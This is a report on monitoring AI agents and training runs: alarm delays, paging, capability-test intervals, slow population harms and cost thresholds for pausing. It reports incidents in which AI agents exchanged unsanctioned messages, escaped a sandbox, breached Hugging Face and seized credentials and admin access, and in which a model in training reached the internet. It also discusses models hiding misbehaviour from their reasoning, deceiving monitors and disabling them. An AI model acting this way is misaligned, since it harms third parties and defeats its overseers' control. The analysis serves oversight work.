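### Following a whole training run

A training run can also go wrong gradually, as the model learns a bad habit from thousands of tasks that each look almost normal. OpenAI tracks, across training steps, how often its monitors flag misalignment and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

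Tracking flags during a training run is the same problem as tracking a company's daily flag rate. Suppose monitors flag an average of 20 of the 10,000 tasks that a model attempts at each training step, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. If the rate doubles, the next step will show about 40 flags, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the average and easy to notice. If the rate rises by only a fifth, to 24, each step provides 24 × ln(24/20) − 4 = 0.38 units of information. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 18 steps, or about three hours if each step takes ten minutes.

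It is harder to decide what rate of flags is normal, because training is supposed to change the model. More can go wrong in longer tasks, so the number of flags per task may rise even if the model is no less trustworthy. The number may fall because the model has stopped misbehaving or because it has stopped describing its misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Testing successive versions of the model on the same tasks removes the effect of the changing task mix, but it doesn't show whether the monitors can still recognise misconduct.

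### Whom an alarm can wake

When OpenAI has paging (urgent alerts to on-duty staff) switched on, high-priority security alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. The responders examine the evidence and the affected systems, then try to contain the problem.

But false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging engineers around the clock for all its work. A false alarm every four hours is a minor nuisance during the day, but it would wake an engineer twice a night. Diario TI reports that only frontier training alerts can page someone at any hour, while other monitored traffic triggers pages only during working hours and internal Codex use triggers none.

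If staff review alerts only from nine to five, Monday to Friday, they cover 40 of the week's 168 hours, so 76% of problems that start at random times will start outside those hours. Averaged over all alerts, including those raised during working hours, the wait for review is 15 hours. Over a weekend it can reach 64 hours.

Suppose the reviewer checks every 30 minutes, a page takes 15 minutes to arrive and a responder opens it three minutes later. With round-the-clock paging, a person starts examining the problem an average of 33 minutes after it begins. With paging only in working hours, the average is almost 16 hours, and checking every minute instead of every 30 would shorten it by less than 2%.

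The arrangement is strangest for internal Codex, where all traffic goes to the model reviewer, without the probes to reduce the cost, yet nobody is paged about what it finds. OpenAI may still learn a lot from the results, and the employee running the agent may notice a problem first. But the reviewer's speed is of little use in an emergency if nobody sees its findings until later.

Some critical alerts at OpenAI can already pause the affected work automatically, and the company is working on a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the delay at night but make each false alarm more expensive. If an evaluation uses $5,000 of compute an hour and each pause lasts until the next working day begins, a false alarm at a random time would cost about $74,000 on average in lost computing time.

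If one such false alarm happened each week, the company would save money by staffing the other 128 hours of the week. One reviewer on duty for all of those hours, at $60 an hour, would cost $7,680 a week. The saving depends on the night staff being able to recognise a false alarm, which may require knowing the training system well. If only a few engineers know it that well, reducing the number of false alarms matters more than hiring.

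OpenAI has kept working on this kind of monitoring. In November, it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which is listed on its *Safety* news page.

### Two months before the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face incident shows how long a problem can continue before anyone stops it. These are the main dates in 2026:

| Date | Event | Days since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
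| 12 May | The agents' first unsanctioned messages | 0 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an incident | 54 |
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | 60 |

If the opening of the incident counts as the alarm, the detection delay was 54 days. OpenAI then had six days to prevent the breach. Even a weekly review of what the agents were writing to each other would have given the company eight chances to find the messages before 11 July. It needed a monitor that covered this activity more than it needed a faster one.

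The six days after the alarm are just as important, because opening an incident does not protect anyone until someone works out what the agents are doing and stops them. If the response had started by pausing the agents, investigators could have taken the same six days while the agents did no further work.

The damage also continued after the first break-in. Diario TI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the platform, then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. A monitoring loop too slow to prevent the breach could still have prevented some of the later harm.

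### What the replay can prove

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face. The Tribune quotes the company as saying the alert would have given responders "time to interrupt the activity".

The 30 minutes and the 54 days start from different events. The replay result measures time from the escape, when the agents had already been exchanging unsanctioned messages for weeks, so it doesn't show whether the new monitors would have raised an alarm in May. An alarm then would have given the company 60 days instead of 30 hours.

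Whether 30 hours is enough depends on who receives the alert. The breach happened on a Saturday, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have come between Thursday evening and Friday evening. Evaluations now trigger pages only in working hours, so someone would probably have seen the alert on Friday. If the same events had happened a day later, the alert could have gone unseen until Monday, after the breach. In either case, the planned automatic pause would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape if the system rated the alert as critical.

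The replay also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after studying this incident and the engineers knew what kind of behaviour the system had to catch. The company ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check of the result. A replay also can't show whether cutting off some of the agents would have changed what the others did.

The missing false positive rate is an even bigger gap. A monitor that raised an alarm every half hour, whatever the agents did, would have matched the replay's result. OpenAI has not published detection rates for the system either, although it tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. The limits on paging suggest that false alarms are frequent enough to be a burden, but the rate can't be worked out from those limits.

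### The September case

The September case, in which a model in training reached the live internet, is better evidence of how quickly monitoring can work. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI pages people at any hour only for frontier training, so three minutes is probably close to the fastest the company can respond.

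Even so, the company knows about this case because its monitors caught it. An escape they missed would not appear in the record unless someone discovered it another way. If we count the replay and the September case as two independent tests, a monitor with a 22% detection rate would catch both about one time in 20, so two successes can't establish that the system catches most escapes.

The alarm was also by far the shortest part of the loop. It took 18 minutes, whereas OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days to strengthen its containment, resuming on 1 October. The fast alarm let the company examine the problem before it grew, but a company with several such incidents a year would lose far more time to repairs than to detection.

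### Monitoring customers' agents

For external users, OpenAI runs a version of the system when models that exceed its critical threshold for cybersecurity use tools. Unlike the internal system, this version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams.

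This lets people who know what the agent was supposed to do triage the alerts, and it keeps the conversation more private. But the response time depends on the customer. A bank with security staff on duty all night may react in minutes, while a small company may not read the alert until the next day. If the user is attempting an attack, showing them the alert won't help, so OpenAI still needs separate safeguards against misuse.

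The system examines requests that use tools through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those sent through the older Chat Completions API. It also complies with zero data retention, which can leave it with less context than the internal monitor has. Anthropic's approach of searching records in the customer's own storage preserves more of that context.

### How far the designs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind carry over

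Cunningham et al. at Anthropic and Kramár et al. at Google DeepMind combined probes with language models to catch people misusing a model, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents that misbehave on their own.

The difference affects what the monitor has to read. Google DeepMind's probes examine the user's prompt. If an employee asks an agent to speed up a program and the agent takes someone else's credentials to do it, the prompt is harmless and even a perfect prompt monitor would correctly pass it. Anthropic's classifiers also examine the model's answer, so they would have a better chance of catching the theft. But Cunningham and colleagues tested them on attempts to obtain dangerous information, not on long tasks with tools.

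Anthropic's self-assessment, in which Claude rates its own conversation after each response, reviews work more often than OpenAI's March system did. Relying on it to detect misalignment would be risky, because a model that deceives its user might also deceive a monitor that is the same model. OpenAI's reviewer is separate from the session it judges, and the system's last layer compares the agent's account with network logs. Some risk remains, since two models from the same company may share blind spots, but the logs provide evidence that the agent's explanation alone can't.

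Anthropic's classifiers can stop a dangerous answer before the user receives all of it, so no person has to respond in time. An agent's harmful action is often harder to recognise from a single step, so a developer that watches its own agents can reasonably block the few actions that can't be undone and review the rest of the trajectory every few minutes.

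## Measuring capabilities and slow harms over months

Watching agents minute by minute reveals only the skills they use. A model may be able to break into a power company's network long before anyone asks it to, so developers look for dangerous skills with capability tests, which can take weeks. Other harms build up over months and are spread across so many people that each session looks normal. Checking for these problems every minute would be pointless, but once a year may be far too slow.

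### How the test interval sets the safety margin

Suppose a developer measures its model's hacking skill by how many hours a human expert needs for tasks the model completes half the time. Suppose also that this measure doubles every four months and that the developer considers 40 hours dangerous. The measure then grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months (2^(3/4)), 2.8 in six months and 8 in twelve.

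If the developer runs a test just before the skill reaches the alarm threshold, nobody notices the crossing until the next test. The skill keeps growing during that interval, during the next test and while engineers build safeguards. To have the safeguards ready in time, the developer needs

*alarm threshold* = *danger level* / (*m* × 2^((*T* + *E* + *B*)/*d*))

Here *T* is the test interval, *E* the time a test takes, *B* the time needed to build safeguards and *d* the doubling time, all in months. The factor *m* allows for measurement error, since the true skill may be up to *m* times the score. This is the earlier deadline condition with months converted into growth.

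Say a test takes one month, safeguards take four months and *m* is 1.5. The last column of the table assumes the scores are accurate.

| Test interval | Growth before safeguards are ready | Margin, with measurement error | Alarm threshold | Safeguards ready early by, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 9.4 hours | 2.8 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 times | 6.7 hours | 3.8 months |
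| 6 months | 6.7 times | 10 times | 4.0 hours | 5.3 months |
| 12 months | 19 times | 29 times | 1.4 hours | 8.3 months |

Even yearly tests can be safe if the threshold is low enough. But the safeguards would then be ready more than eight months before they are needed, on average, and customers would face needless refusals in the meantime. Monthly tests would cut the average wait to under three months, but the developer would be testing all the time.

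The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the skill doubles every three months instead of four, a developer that tests quarterly with a threshold of 6.7 hours could finish its safeguards two months late.

A developer that stops training as soon as the alarm goes off needs a much smaller margin, because the model stops improving while engineers build the safeguards. With quarterly tests, the alarm threshold could rise from 6.7 hours to 13.3. Starting on the safeguards before the alarm has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to start work when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding that it has.

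### How far off a score can be

Part of the measurement error is random. If scores from repeated tests scatter by about 25% around the true skill level, that level will be less than 1.5 times a given score about 95% of the time, so the example uses 1.5.

Using more tasks reduces this scatter. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) proposed testing autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would pass a given task 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If the results were independent, it would set off the alarm in about 77% of test rounds with the policy's five example tasks and in about 95% with 20 such tasks.

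Repeating a test doesn't help if testers fail to get the model to do its best work. OpenAI therefore tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best tools available, and still treats each result as a lower bound on what users may achieve later. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, but it considered a large underestimate of capabilities unlikely.

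If better tools could double a model's skill after the test, *m* would rise from 1.5 to 3, and the quarterly threshold would fall to 3.3 hours. A developer can partly avoid this drop by retesting the model whenever better tools appear.

### How Anthropic's schedule changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to train the same model without improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to have its tests raise the alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. That left room for fourfold growth between tests and a further factor of 1.5 during a test. If a training run quadruples effective compute in four months, it takes about five weeks to grow by a factor of 1.5, so the testers would have to finish within that time.

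The sixfold buffer left no margin for building safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. It also left no margin for measurement error unless the tests finished early.

In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six months. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and it said the short interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This complaint is reasonable, but with the longer interval, the skill in the example grows 1.7 times as much between tests. To keep the same threshold, the more thorough tests would have to reduce the possible underestimate by the same factor, say from 2.5 times to 1.5 times.

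Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was too immature for anyone to determine how large a buffer should be. Its tests in one area had never been designed to establish a buffer. The distance between a developer's alarm threshold and the danger level is still a buffer, even if the developer doesn't state it. When the right size is uncertain, it's safer to calculate the buffer for the fastest plausible growth than to leave it unstated.

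Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) partly replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve before the next full round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. This is sensible because it shortens the interval before the next tests when a model is close to the threshold.

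Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A new internal model that appears just after that date could go undescribed for seven months, long enough for the skill in the example to grow by a factor of 3.4.

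To prevent this, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the 30 days start only once the company has made that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

The 2026 policy also promises a pause only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. In other cases the developer may keep training while it builds safeguards, so the margin must also cover that time, which is uncertain. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the company's safety roadmap are not hard commitments.

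### Calendar triggers and event triggers

A compute trigger adjusts the time between tests to the speed of progress. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, a test after every fourfold increase would come about every 7.6 months. If progress became twice as fast, or 81-fold per year, the same rule would require a test about every 3.8 months. On a fixed six-month schedule, that speedup would raise the growth in effective compute between tests from threefold to ninefold.

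But compute is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. A model can also become more dangerous after training, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools. Anthropic's first policy required tests at fixed intervals to catch these improvements, because nobody could measure them well enough to use them as a trigger for testing.

OpenAI's framework uses events to trigger tests. The company must test every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do, even if only employees use the agent. It must also reassess an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier assessment unreliable. The last trigger is an update that increases capability by an unexpectedly large amount, which is partly circular because the company has to run some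 kind of test to discover the increase.

Anthropic says Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's own. In the first version, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Public rules also combine scheduled checks with checks triggered by events. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, while California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is binding. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit both in a separate governance framework, but its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

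| Source of the schedule | Calendar trigger | Event trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No fixed interval | A new frontier model, a much stronger agent, or a major change in how people can use a model |
| EU code of practice | Updated report on the most capable models at least every six months | Lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, for example by compute or access to tools |
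| SB 53 | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | New or substantially modified frontier models need a public report before release |

Regular reports don't guarantee new measurements, because a developer could send California a summary every three months and base two of them on the same tests. The safest rule is to test whenever an event occurs, and never to go longer between tests than the margin allows. In the example, a developer with an alarm threshold of 6.7 hours could wait up to three months to test again if no event occurred.

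### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Suppose the hardest tasks in the developer's collection take an expert eight hours. The collection can trigger an alarm at 6.7 hours, but the score stops rising once the model completes nearly every task. The model's skill then takes a little over nine months to grow from 8 hours to 40. During that time, the developer can't tell from the score whether its safeguards are on schedule or whether progress has sped up. The collection therefore has to include tasks beyond the danger level, not just beyond the alarm threshold.

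This has happened to one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It said in 2026 that its test tasks no longer gave reliable estimates for the longest lengths. Anyone using such a measure as an alarm should treat a score near the top as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, and had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5. The precaution therefore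 depends on whether a model is clearly more capable than a known one, a simpler question that the company can answer even when its tests of the threshold are no longer informative.

Harder tasks take a lot of work to make. Having three experts each attempt 20 tasks of 40 hours, just to check how long the tasks take, requires 2,400 hours. Models also improve while the developer prepares the tasks. If a new collection takes six months to build and should last a year after that, it has to reach about 23 times the model's current level, assuming that level doubles every four months (2^(18/4)).

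Until the new tasks are ready, the developer can extend the old trend. Suppose the last reliable score was six hours on 1 January. With the same allowance for error, the true skill may have been nine hours, and on the old trend it would reach 40 hours after 8.6 months. The developer should treat the model as dangerous from mid-September unless new evidence shows otherwise. This is a weak substitute for a measurement because it can't detect a change in the trend, but it's better than reading a flat score as a sign that progress has stopped.

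### Raising the alarm too early or too late

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on tests run over the previous few days. Under one of the definitions in OpenAI's framework, a model's cyber capabilities are critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

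This designation was precautionary, because OpenAI only had to show that its evidence did not rule out Astra being able to do these things. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Whether such a rule makes sense depends on the cost of each error. Suppose early safeguards cost a developer $200 million in delays and lost customers, while late ones cause $10 billion of damage. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, acting now is cheaper on average when

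*p* × $10 billion > (1 − *p*) × $200 million

This holds whenever *p* is above about 2%, so a developer that waited until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would wait far too long.

Developers can usually correct an early alarm. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a closer look showed that a test had been too cautious, the company would design a better test and update the policy before continuing training. OpenAI can also test Astra further and relax its controls if the evidence justifies it. A late alarm is harder to correct, because customers may already have the model or a thief may have copied it.

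But a precautionary rule needs a test that can clear a model. If the available tests can never bring *p* below 2%, every new model will set off the alarm, whether or not it is dangerous. The developer then has to keep the safeguards on permanently or find a better test.

Some thresholds almost guarantee a late alarm. OpenAI's framework gives two signs that a model has reached the critical level in self-improvement. The early sign is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The late sign is that AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, about three more generations of improvement will have arrived before anyone can confirm the late sign.

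Anthropic's current threshold for automated research includes a sudden doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models. The company counts the threshold as crossed as soon as it expects the doubling, which could avoid much of the delay of waiting to measure it. However, it says that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A forecast can come early enough to be useful, but it is less convincing than a measured rate, and experts may disagree about it.

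### Harm that no single case reveals

Capability tests are of little use against harm that builds up across a population, and the frameworks mostly leave such harm out. OpenAI focuses most on capabilities whose severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a slow harm that people could still reverse falls outside that main focus. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it thought many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does, however, list harmful manipulation.

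Suppose two million people a month ask a health assistant about their symptoms. Without it, 10% of them would put off seeing a doctor. The assistant is slightly too reassuring, so 10.5% do, an extra 10,000 people each month.

In most conversations, "wait a few days" is good advice. Even a monitor that found all 210,000 people who put off a visit couldn't identify the fewer than 5% who did so because of the assistant, since the conversations don't show this. A better monitor of single conversations wouldn't solve the problem. The harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the assistant, so measuring it requires comparing groups of people.

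Sidhu and colleagues conclude that developers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with such diffuse effects, and that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. This is probably too pessimistic for a company that can compare outcomes itself, but it is close to true for the many companies that don't know what happens to their users after a conversation ends.

### Complaints and incident databases

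The 2025 finding that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. A company can estimate how many went unnoticed by comparing the incidents people reported with those its monitors found. Suppose the monitors found 200 incidents in a year and people reported 150, with 60 on both lists. People reported 30% of the incidents that the monitors found (60 of 200). If they also reported 30% of the rest, the total was 150/0.3 = 500. The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 went unnoticed. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that are too subtle for people to notice are often missed by monitors too.

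Complaints can reveal a slow harm quickly. If one in 200 of the extra people who delay treatment complains, the health company gets 50 more complaints a month. It normally gets 400, with a standard deviation of 20, so this is a rise of 2.5 standard deviations, which a CUSUM would detect in about three months. A news story about AI and health could easily cause a larger rise without any new harm, so the company should check whether complaints about something unrelated, such as billing, have also risen.

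Complaints reveal a harm only if people know that something has gone wrong. A patient who delayed treatment may never connect a worse illness with the assistant's advice, and a rejected job applicant can't see how the hiring tool treated other applicants. Complaints are much better at revealing a wrong charge or an offensive answer.

Public incident databases collect reports from outside any one company. Sidhu and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public and includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media and includes only events that caused actual harm. The two can therefore give different counts for the same year.

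Neither count is a rate. If reports about health assistants rise from 100 to 150 in a year while their use doubles, reports per user have fallen by a quarter. The AI Incident Database also ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports, which improves coverage but can raise the count without a change in harm. Nobody has settled how to count one model's harm to many people, so harm from the health assistant could be counted as one incident or as 10,000. A company will learn more by searching the databases for kinds of harm it doesn't yet measure than by tracking the totals.

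### Repeated surveys

When people don't recognise a harm, a company can ask about their behaviour instead. The health company could ask a random sample of users every quarter whether they had put off seeing a doctor in the past month.

Detecting small changes requires very large surveys. By the same calculation as for the recruitment tool, the company needs about 58,000 answers in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5%.

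Asking the same people both times reduces the sample size needed, because stable differences between them cancel out. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7, about 17,000 people are enough.

A smaller survey can still detect a harm that keeps growing. With 5,000 different people each quarter, the change between two surveys has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so a rise of half a point can't be distinguished from sampling error. But if the share rises by half a point every quarter, the total change after nine months is 1.5 points, or 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonably strong evidence. Monthly surveys of the same size would detect the rise a little sooner, at three times the cost. The question's wording has to stay the same throughout, since a small change can easily shift the answers by more than half a point.

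Even a clear rise may have another cause, such as higher doctors' fees. Asking the same question of people who don't use the assistant helps rule this out, although they may differ from users in other ways. If the company can give a random half of its users a more cautious version of the assistant, comparing the two halves is far more convincing.

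## Deciding what an alarm triggers and who must be told

Someone has to decide how strong evidence must be before the company acts, whether that evidence comes from a quarterly survey or from a monitor that reads an agent's actions. The threshold depends on what the company would do in response. It can pause one agent on weak evidence, but it needs stronger evidence before it shuts down a training run.

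### When acting is cheaper than waiting

Let *p* be the chance that the problem behind an alarm is real. Acting when nothing is wrong costs *A*, and waiting when the problem is real costs *W*. On average, a mistaken action then costs (1 − *p*) × *A* and a mistaken wait costs *p* × *W*, so acting is cheaper when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *W*)

The developer choosing between $200 million for early safeguards and $10 billion for late ones used this rule, which gave a threshold of about 2%.

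Suppose the company with a million agent sessions a day can pause a session for ten minutes while someone checks it. A needless pause costs $20 in staff time and inconvenience to the customer, and a harmful session that nobody pauses does $20,000 of damage. The company should pause a session when the chance of a real problem exceeds 20/20,020, or about 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 pauses would be mistaken, but together they would cost $19,980, slightly less than the $20,000 of damage prevented by the one correct pause.

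Now suppose an alarm concerns a training run on computers that cost $2 million a day. Shutting the run down for a ten-day investigation costs $20 million. Ignoring a real problem would cause $100 million of damage, but a justified shutdown still costs $20 million, so *W* is the difference, $80 million. The threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20%.

If the alarm has a 5% chance of being real, then under the rule the company should let the run continue. But it can instead pause the run for an hour while engineers investigate, which costs about $83,000. Suppose the engineers recognise 90% of real problems and mistake 5% of false alarms for real ones, and the company shuts the run down only if they report a problem.

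| Response to the alarm | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Shut down at once | $19 million |
| Continue | $4 million |
| Pause for an hour, then decide | $1.4 million |

The pause is worthwhile because it causes little disruption and lets the company learn something before making a more disruptive choice, but it must be reversible. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's database may leave the data unusable, so the company should define safe stopping points before it lets a monitor pause an agent.

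The rule requires a probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. To estimate one, the company can review past alarms in each range of scores and count how many were real. It should check the alarms just above the threshold separately, because they may be real far less often than the average alarm. If 7.5% of all alarms are real, perhaps only 1 in 2,000 of the lowest-scoring ones is, and pausing for those would lose money.

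*W* also includes only the harm that acting can still prevent.

### A ladder of responses

The same rule gives a different threshold for each possible response. The table uses invented costs for the company's agents and assumes that a harmful session does $20,000 of damage, all of which the response would prevent or help to prevent.

| Step | What the company does | Cost if the alarm is false | Worth taking above |
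|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Keeps the full record of the session | 1 cent | 1 in 2 million |
| Look more closely | Has a second program investigate | $1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pause pending review | Holds the agent until a person decides | $20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stop | Ends the session and revokes its credentials | $500 | 2.4% |
| Notify | Tells the customer and anyone else affected | $2,000 | 9% |

One session in 100,000 is harmful, so it is worth logging every session but not examining every one more closely. An alarm from the company's single-stage monitor is real 0.09% of the time, which is enough to justify a closer look but not quite enough to justify a pause. If the second monitor agrees, the chance that the alarm is real rises to 7.5%. That is enough to justify stopping the session, but pausing it prevents the same harm at a twenty-fifth of the cost, so the company should pause first and stop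 after the review.

Notification doesn't always have to be reserved for the highest alarm level. If the agent may be attacking another firm's servers and a warning could save that firm $1 million, a notification that costs $2,000 is worth sending when the probability of an attack is above 0.2%.

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents act against their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include automatically shutting down the agent runs involved and pausing similar agents. This fits the cost rule because the agent that misbehaved is the most likely to do more harm, and a pause is a less disruptive way to hold similar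 agents until someone has checked them.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want operators to have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) Without such a policy, an agent that disables its monitor would look exactly like one that behaves well.

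De-escalation needs rules too. Before restarting agents, operators should rebuild them from verified versions, test the monitors and shutdown mechanisms, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also record the remaining risk they have decided to accept.

### Continue until confirmed, or pause until cleared

Every alarm that a person must review needs a default for what the agent does in the meantime. The agent can either continue until someone confirms the problem or stay paused until someone rules it out.

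Suppose alarms wait four hours for review. During that time, a harmful session left running does $5,000 of damage an hour, and pausing a harmless one costs its user $10 an hour. The table shows the daily cost under each of the company's two monitoring designs, excluding the reviewers' pay.

| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Continue until confirmed | Pause until cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
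| Two stages | 8.1 | 100 | $162,000 | $4,000 |
| One stage | 9 | 10,000 | $180,000 | $400,000 |

With two stages, pausing leads to far smaller losses than not pausing, but with one stage it leads to larger losses. The break-even point is 10/(10 + 5,000), so pausing is the better default when more than about 0.2% of alarms are real. A longer queue doesn't change this point, because a longer wait increases both losses by the same factor, but it does increase the loss from choosing the wrong default.

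OpenAI plans to combine the two defaults by pausing work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. With the two-stage design and a four-hour queue, this rule would cost about $24,000 a day, much less than continuing but more than pausing immediately. It would cost less if reviewers could dismiss most false alarms within the 30 minutes.

The strongest reason to pause agents by default is that their failures may unfold faster than people can react. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned of this. Pausing by default also limits the damage when everyone overlooks an alert. The main danger is that an outsider who learns what triggers the monitor can halt a company's agents at will, for example by planting suspicious text on web pages the agents visit. A company can reduce that risk by pausing single sessions and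 requiring more evidence before it pauses them all.

### How earthquake warnings handle the same choice

Earthquake early warning systems have to decide within seconds whether to send an alert. Sensors near the source pick up the first, weaker waves, and software estimates how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere. The alert travels almost instantly to phones and machines, while the most damaging waves move at about 3.5 km per second. If the alert goes out ten seconds after the earthquake begins, people within 35 km get no warning and people 100 km away get about 19 seconds. Waiting another five seconds would improve the estimate but more than double the area that gets no warning.

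In March 2011 the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a public warning roughly nine seconds after a sensor first detected the magnitude 9.0 Tōhoku earthquake. The early estimate of its size was far too low, so the warning left out the Tokyo area, which later shook strongly.

Thresholds differ according to what the recipients will do. The Japanese agency sends forecasts to railways and other specialised users based on data from one station, but normally requires data from at least two before it warns the public. On the US West Coast, the MyShake app alerts its users to earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5 if they can expect at least weak shaking. Emergency messages, which go to all phones in an area, require at least magnitude 5 and somewhat stronger shaking. Google's Android system has a quiet "Be Aware" alert and a "Take Action" alert that overrides a phone's silent setting.

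The harm from false alerts has mostly been lost time. In August 2016 electrical noise at one Japanese station produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. Some trains stopped, but the agency cancelled the forecast within seconds, and the general public received no warning because public warnings required detection by a second station. In January 2018 the agency's software mistook two small earthquakes for one large one and warned millions of people. Some trains stopped again.

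Missed alerts can do far more harm than false ones. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, Google's system first estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. It sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, although about ten million people were close enough to need one. About half a million people got the quieter alert instead. More than 55,000 people died in the disaster, and nobody knows how many of them a louder alert would have saved. Google reports that only three of the first 1,279 events for which the system sent alerts were false. Given the difference in harm, so few false alerts may mean that the threshold was too high.

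People can also object to a threshold that works as designed. In July 2019, Los Angeles's earthquake alert app sent no alerts during two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest because the expected shaking in the city was below the alert threshold. Residents who felt the shaking complained, and the city lowered the threshold.

An AI company can use the Japanese arrangement directly. It can send early, uncertain alerts to a program that pauses the agent, since a program won't start ignoring alarms after many false ones. The company can then wait for a second source of evidence before waking an engineer.

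### The legal deadlines

The law sets thresholds and deadlines of its own for telling the authorities. These were the main rules for AI developers in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Clock starts when the company | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | becomes aware of the incident | No |
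| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | In force | "Without undue delay" | The Act doesn't define it | No |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | becomes aware that its model caused the harm, or may have | For tracking, not for reporting |
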